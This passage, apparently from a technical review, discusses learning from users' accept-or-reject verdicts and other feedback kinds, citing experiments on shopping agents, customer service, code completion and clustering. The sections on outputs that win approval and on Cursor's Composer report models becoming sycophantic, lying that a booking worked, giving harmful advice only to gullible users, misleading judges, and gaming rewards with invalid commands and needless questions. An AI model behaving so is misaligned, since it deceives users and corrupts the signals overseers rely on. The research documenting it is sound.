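The four good runs then dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of a model that judges itself, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. Clear verdicts were rare, so these runs had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 from the true outcome. Kongsilp does not settle the cause but proposes limiting the true outcome to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity explains the drop. Repetition may also contribute. The system replays roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons every night, so at two a day each lesson stays in training for about three weeks instead of two days, and the model could easily overfit to so few examples.

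Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation exaggerates the effect of bad lessons. A model that has already collapsed can only produce failures, so a low score also causes a high share of them. Most of the correlation comes from differences between judges. Among the models that judged themselves, the share of failures only weakly predicted the score.

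The first night is better evidence because every run starts with about the same skill. A reader was the judge in 20 runs. Seven of them learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never had any lessons.

All of these results come from small models and simulated users, usually with three to five runs per condition. The runs with other judges also trained on second attempts, which never occurred when the true outcome was the judge, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap. If a model had to learn something subtler than finishing a purchase, bad examples might harm it less, or it might be harder to train on so few good ones.

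### Thanks from someone who cannot see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also ran the third reader on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database while talking to a simulated customer. The customer sees only the conversation. The model served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days.

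One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer didn't know that, so they thanked it warmly and wrote, "That is all I needed." The reader was 99% confident that this was full approval, and it was right about what the customer meant.

Only 20% of the lessons chosen this way were successes. The rest were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. Reading reactions more accurately would not fix this, because the reactions did not contain the missing information about whether the model had succeeded.

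The damage was clearest for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on airline tasks. Its success rate fell from 25% to 2% when it learned from reactions but rose from 28% to 35% when it learned from the true outcome.

The results over the whole exam, which included phone-support tasks that the model never practised, are less clear. The score fell from 23% to 4% with the reader and to 13% with the true outcome, but with only three runs each, the gap between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. About three quarters of the true-outcome lessons were airline tasks, which may have narrowed the model's skills. A smaller model ended slightly higher with the reader than with the true outcome, probably because it had few lessons and so changed little. There was also no untrained model to compare with.

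### Outputs that win approval

Training on acceptances changes which outputs people see. If flattery makes people more likely to accept an answer but doesn't make the answer better, training will favour flattery along with whatever else people like.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

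The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they probably shared the new reward's weakness. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the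 model used memory and recent data.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model for Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to getting a heart emoji from users. A reward model learned to predict hearts from a million examples, in which every message without a heart counted as a negative example. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

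| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The same version wrote about 2,080 extra messages containing "bye".

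Some of the gain may well be real, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone is arguably part of what people want. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so hearts are a poor indicator of whether an answer is true.

The results can be much worse when approval depends on something the user can't see. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) used KTO to train a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had worked. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data.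 The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues trained a model on a therapy-style task in which only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between it and the original model. Because the researchers designed the gullible users to reward this behaviour, the experiment shows that training can produce it, but not how many real users would reward it.

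The best-known test with human judges is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. They trained models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, trying two reward models for the answers. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one reward model and from 47% to 70% under the other. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The proportion of correct outputs barely changed.

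Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. It cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from the text the model received, and it left the stories out of the reward model's input entirely. They repeated the training for one of the two reward models with full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with people.

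Wen and colleagues' results on the stories are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. But together with the correction, they suggest that what the judge can see matters a great deal. A reward model that is not given the story can reward an answer only for how convincing it sounds.

It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after the next stage, which trained them on preferences between pairs of answers. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The origin of sycophancy may differ between developers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language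 Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of sycophancy in models without this later training did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The open models learned from collections of paired answers, whereas the update used ratings from ChatGPT's own users. A model can also be sycophantic before it is trained on any ratings and become more so afterwards.

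Sycophantic answers may also make the user's later verdicts less reliable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites one experiment in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position, and another in which it made it harder for them to correct misconceptions in a technical task.

### Suggestions that users can check

Code completion suits accept-or-reject learning much better. Programmers see the whole suggestion before they decide, can run the code afterwards, and have little reason to accept a suggestion out of politeness.

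The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these verdicts. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs at most two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

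In a simplified form, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Without the penalty, the model would gain by showing anything that had any chance at all. (The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of possible edits elsewhere in the code.)

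The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before, and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

Acceptance rate doesn't show whether the code was correct or whether the programmer deleted it ten minutes later. It also doesn't count useful suggestions that the model withheld, and it can rise because the model sticks to obvious completions. Testing code doesn't always reveal that it is wrong. The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run them, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that the judges wrote.

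Cursor has since added later evidence for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that an updated version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both measures depend on what programmers do after they have spent some time with the result.

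Composer still learned to exploit its reward. The training system originally discarded attempts with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits. The company argues that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in a simulation. That seems right when users need working code, but less so when the trick is flattery, which they may enjoy.

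### When an accept is informative

An accept is evidence of a good result only if users accept good results more often than bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of a good result after an accept = odds before × P(accept | good) / P(accept | bad)

The ratio at the end can vary widely between similar tasks. Before training any models on τ²-bench, Kongsilp compared the reader's answers with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. In retail, the reader answered yes after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so a yes multiplied the odds of success by about eight. In airline tasks, it answered yes after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so a yes divided the odds by five. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the model to refuse the customer's request, and people rarely thank someone warmly for refusing. These ratios are rough because the reader answered yes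 only 34 times.

Even with a ratio of eight, most attempts that get a yes will be failures if the model rarely succeeds. If a model completes 5% of retail tasks, about 70% of the attempts that get a yes will be failures. If it completes half of the tasks, about 11% will be.

The ratio also has to apply to the system's current outputs, because training on acceptances can make people more likely to accept bad outputs. If people accept 90% of correct programs, the increase in acceptance of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues measured would lower the ratio from 3.0 to 1.9. A designer can watch for this by checking a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs against the true result after each round of training.

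Some results, such as how well a magazine cover sells, appear only later, and these are usually worth waiting for. An airline could ask customers for a verdict after they have checked their bookings, and a shop could record which purchases customers return. Kongsilp suggests learning from actions like these instead of from what users say, since a user can be polite and still give up without buying anything.

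## Compared with other ways of learning preferences

A returned purchase is better evidence than a polite thank-you, but it arrives late, and many tasks have no equivalent. The system can also ask the user for more than a yes or no. The magazine editor could choose the better of two photographs, crop one, answer a question or write down a rule. Each of these can give the system more information than accepting or rejecting a photograph, if the editor can do it.

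### Other kinds of feedback on a clustering

Other interactive clustering methods let the analyst link pairs of items, ask for groups to be split or merged, or choose which features the algorithm uses. Srivastava and colleagues justify TINDER partly by arguing that all three require the analyst to know something about the data and what they are looking for, and so may not suit someone who is still exploring. They did not test this argument with people, and it seems right for only some of the alternatives.

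A *must-link* constraint puts two items in the same group, and a *cannot-link* constraint keeps them apart. In the earlier example of the four clumps of customers, the system could ask whether an old customer who spends little belongs with an old customer who spends a lot. A yes favours the split by age and a no favours the split by spending, so the system learns as much from one answer as from the rejection of a whole clustering. The analyst need not have thought of either split beforehand. *Clustering With Pairwise Relationships* (2018) notes that users can guide a clustering with links without having particular classes in mind. *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2016) treats questions about pairs as friendlier than questions about a clustering of the whole data set.

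TINDER's claim is therefore doubtful when the system picks the pairs, but more reasonable when the analyst has to find them, because finding them takes some familiarity with the data.

The main weakness of pairs is that each answer conveys little information. If the archive has ten equal groups, two random photographs belong together only 10% of the time, so an answer carries about half a bit on average, and it directly concerns only two of the 10,000 photographs. Mistakes can also spread. If A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C, so a system that treats links as strict rules may merge two whole groups because of one wrong answer. *Semi-Supervised Clustering with Inaccurate Pairwise Annotations* (Gribel, Gendreau and Vidal, 2021) treats links as noisy evidence instead. In its model, the probability that a user links two items depends on which groups they belong to. The paper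 found that even sparse and inaccurate links significantly improved the clustering.

Asking to split a group, as in the framework of Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, is close to rejecting it and giving the reason that it is too broad. Knowing this reason lets the editor divide a broad group of street scenes, whereas a rejection in TINDER discourages the group.

Merging requires more of the editor, who has to compare two groups and decide that they belong together. That decision may be only partly right, and *Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (2013) allows for merge requests where only some of the items in the two groups share a target group. Its algorithms also change only the groups that the user mentions, so a complaint about the landscapes doesn't alter a good group of portraits.

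TINDER's claim holds best for feature selection. An analyst who can tell the algorithm to use age and ignore spending doesn't need to teach it that through rejections. Language models have made such instructions much easier to give. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to group the same images in different ways depending on a condition named in the prompt. *ClusterFusion* (2025) reports that adding domain knowledge and user preferences to the prompt raised accuracy from 53.8 to 66.0 on a collection of texts about OpenAI Codex. The system described in *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) also accepts a stated purpose or a target number of groups. An editor who wants photographs grouped by the number of people in them should type that, but one who can only ask for "presence" will probably get a grouping based on whatever the model associates with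 the word.

So verdicts have a clear advantage when the editor can see that a group is useless but can't tell whether it is too broad, too narrow or based on the wrong feature. The survey *Semi-Supervised Constrained Clustering* (2023) concludes that no kind of constraint is best in general. It suggests comparing them by how much they help for the same effort, how easily people can provide them and how reliable the answers are. Srivastava and colleagues measured none of these with real analysts.

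### Fixing one part of what is on the screen

Links make less sense when groups contain smaller groups. Vikram and Dasgupta (2016), in *Interactive Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that an elephant belongs with a tiger in a group of animals but not in a group of cats. They use *triplets* instead, such as "elephant and tiger belong in a group that excludes the snake". An editor might similarly say that a portrait of a sailor and a portrait of a dancer belong in a group that excludes the harbour view.

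Their system arranges the items in a tree and shows the user a small part of it containing ten items. The user either accepts this part or gives one triplet that it violates. The system keeps a probability distribution over trees, based on how well each tree explains the data, and gives zero probability to any tree that violates a triplet. It explores the remaining trees by repeatedly cutting off a branch and reattaching it somewhere the triplets allow.

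Most of the tree has to be inferred from the data, because people can't compare enough triplets to determine it themselves. An archive of 10,000 photographs contains about 167 billion triplets. Choosing them well could reduce the number of answers needed for a balanced tree to roughly *n* log *n*, but that is still around 130,000.

Vikram and Dasgupta tested five ways of choosing what to show, using simulated users and four data sets with 93 to 150 items each. Showing the whole tree worked best, though nobody could read a large one. Alternating between random parts of the tree and the parts where the system was most uncertain came second. Showing only uncertain parts did slightly worse, showing only random parts did worse still, and asking for the odd one out of three random items did worst. Random parts help because the trees the system rates as most probable may all contain the same mistake.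 The system then registers no uncertainty there, so a method that shows only uncertain parts would never check it. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles human error.

In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) study this kind of feedback more generally. The system shows its predictions for several items at once, and the user accepts them all or corrects one. The user sees each item in context, can choose a mistake they are sure about, and needs only one click if everything is right.

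However, the most obvious mistake may be the least useful one to correct. Suppose the editor accepts every photograph with a brightness of at least 100, but the system accepts a photograph only if it is at least as bright as one the editor has already approved. The system shows ten photographs with brightnesses of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and wrongly predicts that the editor will reject them all. An editor who starts with the most obvious mistake corrects the photograph at 1,000, then the one at 900, and needs ten rounds to get through the page. An editor who starts with the darkest photograph needs only one round, because the system then accepts all the brighter ones.

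Dasgupta and Luby prove that learning still succeeds however the user chooses. With *c* items per page and N possible criteria, the number of rounds needed to predict all but a share ε of pages perfectly, with probability 1 − δ, grows at most in proportion to:

(*c* / ε) · log(N / δ)

With 1,024 brightness thresholds, ten photographs per page, ε at 10% and δ at 1%, the full formula gives about 4,600 pages. This guarantee covers even the worst possible choices, and an ordinary editor should need far fewer pages.

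### What the editor has to be able to do

The same trade-off between information and ability applies outside clustering.

In a **demonstration**, the user provides a good output. The editor could supply a past cover or send a photographer to make a new one. Picking the best photograph from an archive of 4,096 would convey up to 12 bits, compared with at most one for a verdict. But people can recognise many good covers that they could not make. One example also doesn't show which features matter. If the cover shows a red-haired woman against a clear sky, the system has to guess whether the editor cares about the hair, the sky or the woman.

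In a **comparison**, the editor says which of two photographs is better. The system sees both, so it doesn't have to guess the baseline. But a comparison conveys only the difference between them. Under the formula for reward-rational choice with λ at 1, the editor has a 73% chance of preferring a photograph that scores 2 to one that scores 1, and the same chance of preferring a 9 to an 8. The system could therefore rank the whole archive without learning whether any of it is good enough to print. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) adds that comparisons leave out the reason for a preference, its strength, and any wish that neither output brings to mind. Training on pairs also doesn't always produce better models, since KTO roughly matched DPO in most tests.

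A **rating** from 1 to 10 can convey up to 3.3 bits, but only if the editor uses the scale consistently. The researchers who rated the same idea twice had a random error of about 1.6 points, which is large on a 10-point scale. A verdict is a rating with two levels, so it conveys less detail but also requires less precision.

In a **correction**, a person changes the output. An editor who crops a lamp post out of a photograph shows that the new version is better and where the fault was. But the editor has to know what is wrong and be able to fix it, and the improvement may be small, because cropping a dull photograph well doesn't make it interesting.

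A **question in plain language** can divide the possible criteria in ways that no photograph can. If the editor accepts only one exact combination of ten features, the answer to "Must there be a face?" rules out 512 of the 1,024 candidates, whereas rejecting a photograph rules out only one. But the editor has to know the answer, and people sometimes give wrong answers confidently, as the subjects in the shock experiment did.

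A **written rule** can state exceptions, such as "no faces unless the issue is a profile", that would take many verdicts to convey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the cases it should cover, and an editor who has never seen a lamp post ruin a cover is unlikely to write a rule about lamp posts.

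| Feedback | What the editor must be able to do | What it conveys | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Recognise a good photograph | Better or worse than a baseline | Gives no reason, and the baseline may be unclear |
| Demonstration | Make or find a good cover | One output that meets the whole criterion | The system copies features that don't matter |
| Comparison | See which of two is better | Their order | Both may be unusable |
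| Rating | Use a scale consistently | Roughly how good the photograph is | The scale shifts |
| Correction | Find a fault and fix it | Which change is an improvement | The result may still be poor |
| Question | Know the answer and express it | Whether a feature matters across the archive | The answer is wrong, or the question is irrelevant |
| Written rule | Foresee cases and describe them | General conditions and exceptions | The rule omits something or the system misreads it |

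### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of these involved moving a robot body, one a robot arm and three driving. A program that knew the true reward played the user and gave the following feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10 of short stretches of behaviour
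- comparisons between two stretches
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, in which the expert did better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations
- descriptive preferences, which said which of two clusters was better

The researchers generated about 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind, trained a reward model on each set, and trained a new agent with each reward model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations produced the best ones in the swimming task. At least one other kind of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. In three environments some agents did as well as the expert, but in others, such as the swimming task, all did much worse than an agent trained on the true reward.

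Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. In the two environments they show in detail, agreement with the true reward fell more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions. However, this agreement poorly predicted how well the trained agents performed. Reward models trained on demonstrations agreed only weakly with the true reward but still trained a simulated humanoid to nearly the expert's level.

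The descriptions were like an editor's average score for a whole group of similar photographs. They contained no words, so the result for them is easy to misread. TINDER's analyst gives a cruder form of this feedback by accepting or rejecting a group. The simulated user also knew each cluster's average reward exactly, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect.

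The study also used roughly the same number of answers for each type of feedback, even though some types take more effort. A person can compare two clips in seconds but may need several minutes to demonstrate a task, so 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer than 10,000 comparisons. None of the six types was a plain accept or reject, since the ratings had ten levels. The study is good evidence that comparisons are not always the best choice, but it doesn't show how accept-or-reject verdicts would rank.

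### Letting a language model ask the questions

Li and colleagues, whose formula weighs a user's effort against accuracy, tested their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), on real people. A language model interviews the user for five minutes. Depending on the version, it writes examples for the user to label, asks yes-or-no questions, or asks open-ended questions.

The experiment had 388 participants and three tasks. In the first, GPT-4 predicted which of 16 news and magazine articles a person would like. In the second, it predicted whether they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations. In the third, it predicted which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. GPT-4 scored higher when it gave more probability to the person's actual answers and when it improved early in the five minutes.

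Open-ended questions did better than participants' own written instructions in the article and email tasks, and about as well in the task about stealing bread. They also did better than asking participants to label real articles, whether the system picked the articles at random or for variety. The other tasks had no ready supply of examples, so the researchers made this comparison only in the article task.

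Labelling still has advantages. In the email task, labelling examples written by the model was the only version of GATE that did significantly better than asking the user nothing. Participants also rated how mentally demanding each method was, from 1 to 7, and generally found GATE easier than writing instructions, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no. Open-ended questions gave the most consistent gains, but these simpler responses, which are much like accepting or rejecting an output, took less effort.

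Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's minds. For each test question, the share of people answering yes was about the same after an interview as after writing instructions alone. This is reassuring, although opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out.

These tasks are well suited to asking people questions, because most people can say whether they read about tennis and give some reason for their views on theft. An editor looking for "presence" would find an interview harder to answer, and none of the experiment's tasks had a mainly visual criterion. Each combination of task and method also had only 20 to 30 participants.

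### Editing what the system has inferred

A system can suggest an explanation so that the editor doesn't have to write one from scratch. When the editor chooses a calm seascape over a crowded market, the system might write "You like empty space" and let the editor change it.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. A language model had already identified ten features for each task, such as emotional depth and humour for films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences on these features and could keep or remove each one. Others could adjust each inference on a five-step scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip such films to loving them. A third group only made choices.

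Learning in terms of the ten named features predicted choices much better than using ten random combinations of the model's internal measurements. The gain was 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, without any editing. Editing then changed accuracy by these amounts:

| Kind of editing | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
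| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage shrank with more choices. This makes sense because someone could choose one film over another for dozens of reasons, and an edit can rule out several of them at once.

People liked the edited summaries of their preferences in every case, including the one where editing did not improve accuracy. Summaries built by keeping or removing inferences were more popular for films than for dilemmas, even though predictions improved only for dilemmas. The comparison is imperfect because people judged summaries made with the settings used during the session, while the researchers chose the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards. Still, if an editor agrees that "You like empty space" is right, that is weak evidence that it will predict the next cover they choose.

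### When asking makes the answer worse

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) that 29% of attempts to find out users' preferences produced answers that suited them less well than a generic answer. The *PrefDisco* abstract describes the figure in much the same way, but the paper's detailed results show that the figure measures something else.

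PrefDisco tested 21 language models on ten sets of questions, with simulated users who had hidden preferences about how a model should explain its answer. Each model answered once without asking anything, once after a chance to ask the user up to five questions, and once with the user's preferences supplied. On the scoring scale, 0 means asking did not help, and 100 means it helped as much as supplying the preferences. Each model got one score per set of questions, averaged over about 1,000 users and problems. Of the 210 scores, 61 (29%) were below zero.

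Asking did harm on average in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29%. The share of individual conversations where it did harm could be higher or lower. Several of the 61 scores were within one point of zero, but even the highest of all 210 was only 40.3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

One reason for the poor scores was that the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to do better, but when the researchers fixed the number of questions, extra ones improved the fit to users' preferences on social reasoning and reduced it on mathematics and science. Adapting to the user also made answers less accurate. Accuracy was 65.2% without personalisation, 61.8% when the model was given the preferences and 60.1% when it had to ask for them. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the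 preferences and a third from having to discover them.

Bose and colleagues think the main problem is choosing what to ask. In their version of the test, a task had 20 to 30 features that could matter, but each user cared about only two to four. Suppose the editor cares about three of 25 features. Five questions about randomly chosen features would miss all three about half the time. The editor would still answer each question, and a system that acted on every answer would adjust things the editor never cared about.

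Pep learns from other users which preferences tend to go together, so one answer also gives it evidence about features it hasn't asked about. With five questions, its answers fitted the simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. On one set of mathematics problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their replies. This suggests that many failures in asking questions are avoidable, although Pep's users were also simulated.

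Even when someone answers a good question truthfully, the system can misunderstand their words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written descriptions of how an AI should behave, from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Most people who asked for it only used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some asked for expert consensus and reliable sources, some for every side of an argument, and some for facts that others might find unpopular or politically incorrect. A system that favours expert consensus would satisfy the first group but could easily annoy the last.

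The 49% is approximate because two people who classified the same descriptions agreed only moderately. The descriptions averaged only about 40 words, so they probably reflect whatever came to mind first, but people write instructions in much the same way. Two editors could both ask for "presence" when one wants a direct gaze and the other wants a single figure in a wide landscape. Showing each of them a few photographs would reveal the difference faster than asking them to define the word.

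### Combining verdicts with other feedback

Averaging reward models learned from different kinds of feedback is an unreliable way to combine them. When Metz and colleagues averaged the models from all six kinds, the resulting agent did as well as the best single-kind agent in one environment but no better than the average single-kind agent in another. It makes more sense to use each kind of feedback where the user finds it easy to give.

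Suppose the editor wants an exact combination of ten features and can answer questions about six of them. The six answers reduce 1,024 candidates to 16. The system can then find the right one with at most 15 rejections, and the editor never has to describe the other four features. That makes at most 21 answers, compared with up to 1,023 rejections without any questions.

If the editor has no clear idea yet, the system should start by collecting verdicts. The shoppers who looked at sweaters could often state a preference after seeing examples, and an editor who has accepted a dozen photographs is in a similar position. The system could then point out that ten of the twelve have plain backgrounds and ask whether that was the reason. Once it can find many acceptable photographs, accepting more does little to show which is best, and comparing them is a better way to choose the cover.

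The system still has to check any reason a user gives. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for users who reject an output and say why, as in "I wanted something from the 90s". TRACE treats the reason as a proposed requirement, shows several outputs that satisfy it, and adopts it only if none of the reactions contradict it.

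In theory, stated reasons can save a lot of searching. Suppose there are 1,000 possible requirements and the user has three of them. If the system can only detect whether a reaction contradicts the requirement it is testing, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1,000. If it can also correctly identify a missing requirement from half of the informative reactions, the number grows in proportion to 3 / 0.5, or 6. In a film recommendation task, TRACE found a suitable film 73% of the time within 20 attempts and 86% within 60. The best other method, which put the same feedback into a language model's prompt, succeeded 42% and 48% of the time.

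A wrong reason can still pass the test. Suppose the editor says that a photograph is "too cold", and the system proposes that the editor wants warm colours. The editor happens to like several of the next few warm photographs, so nothing contradicts the proposal, and the system stops showing cool ones. But the editor may have meant that the person in the picture looked unfriendly. To catch this, the system would need to occasionally show a photograph that doesn't fit the proposal, such as a smiling face in blue light, and see whether the editor accepts it.
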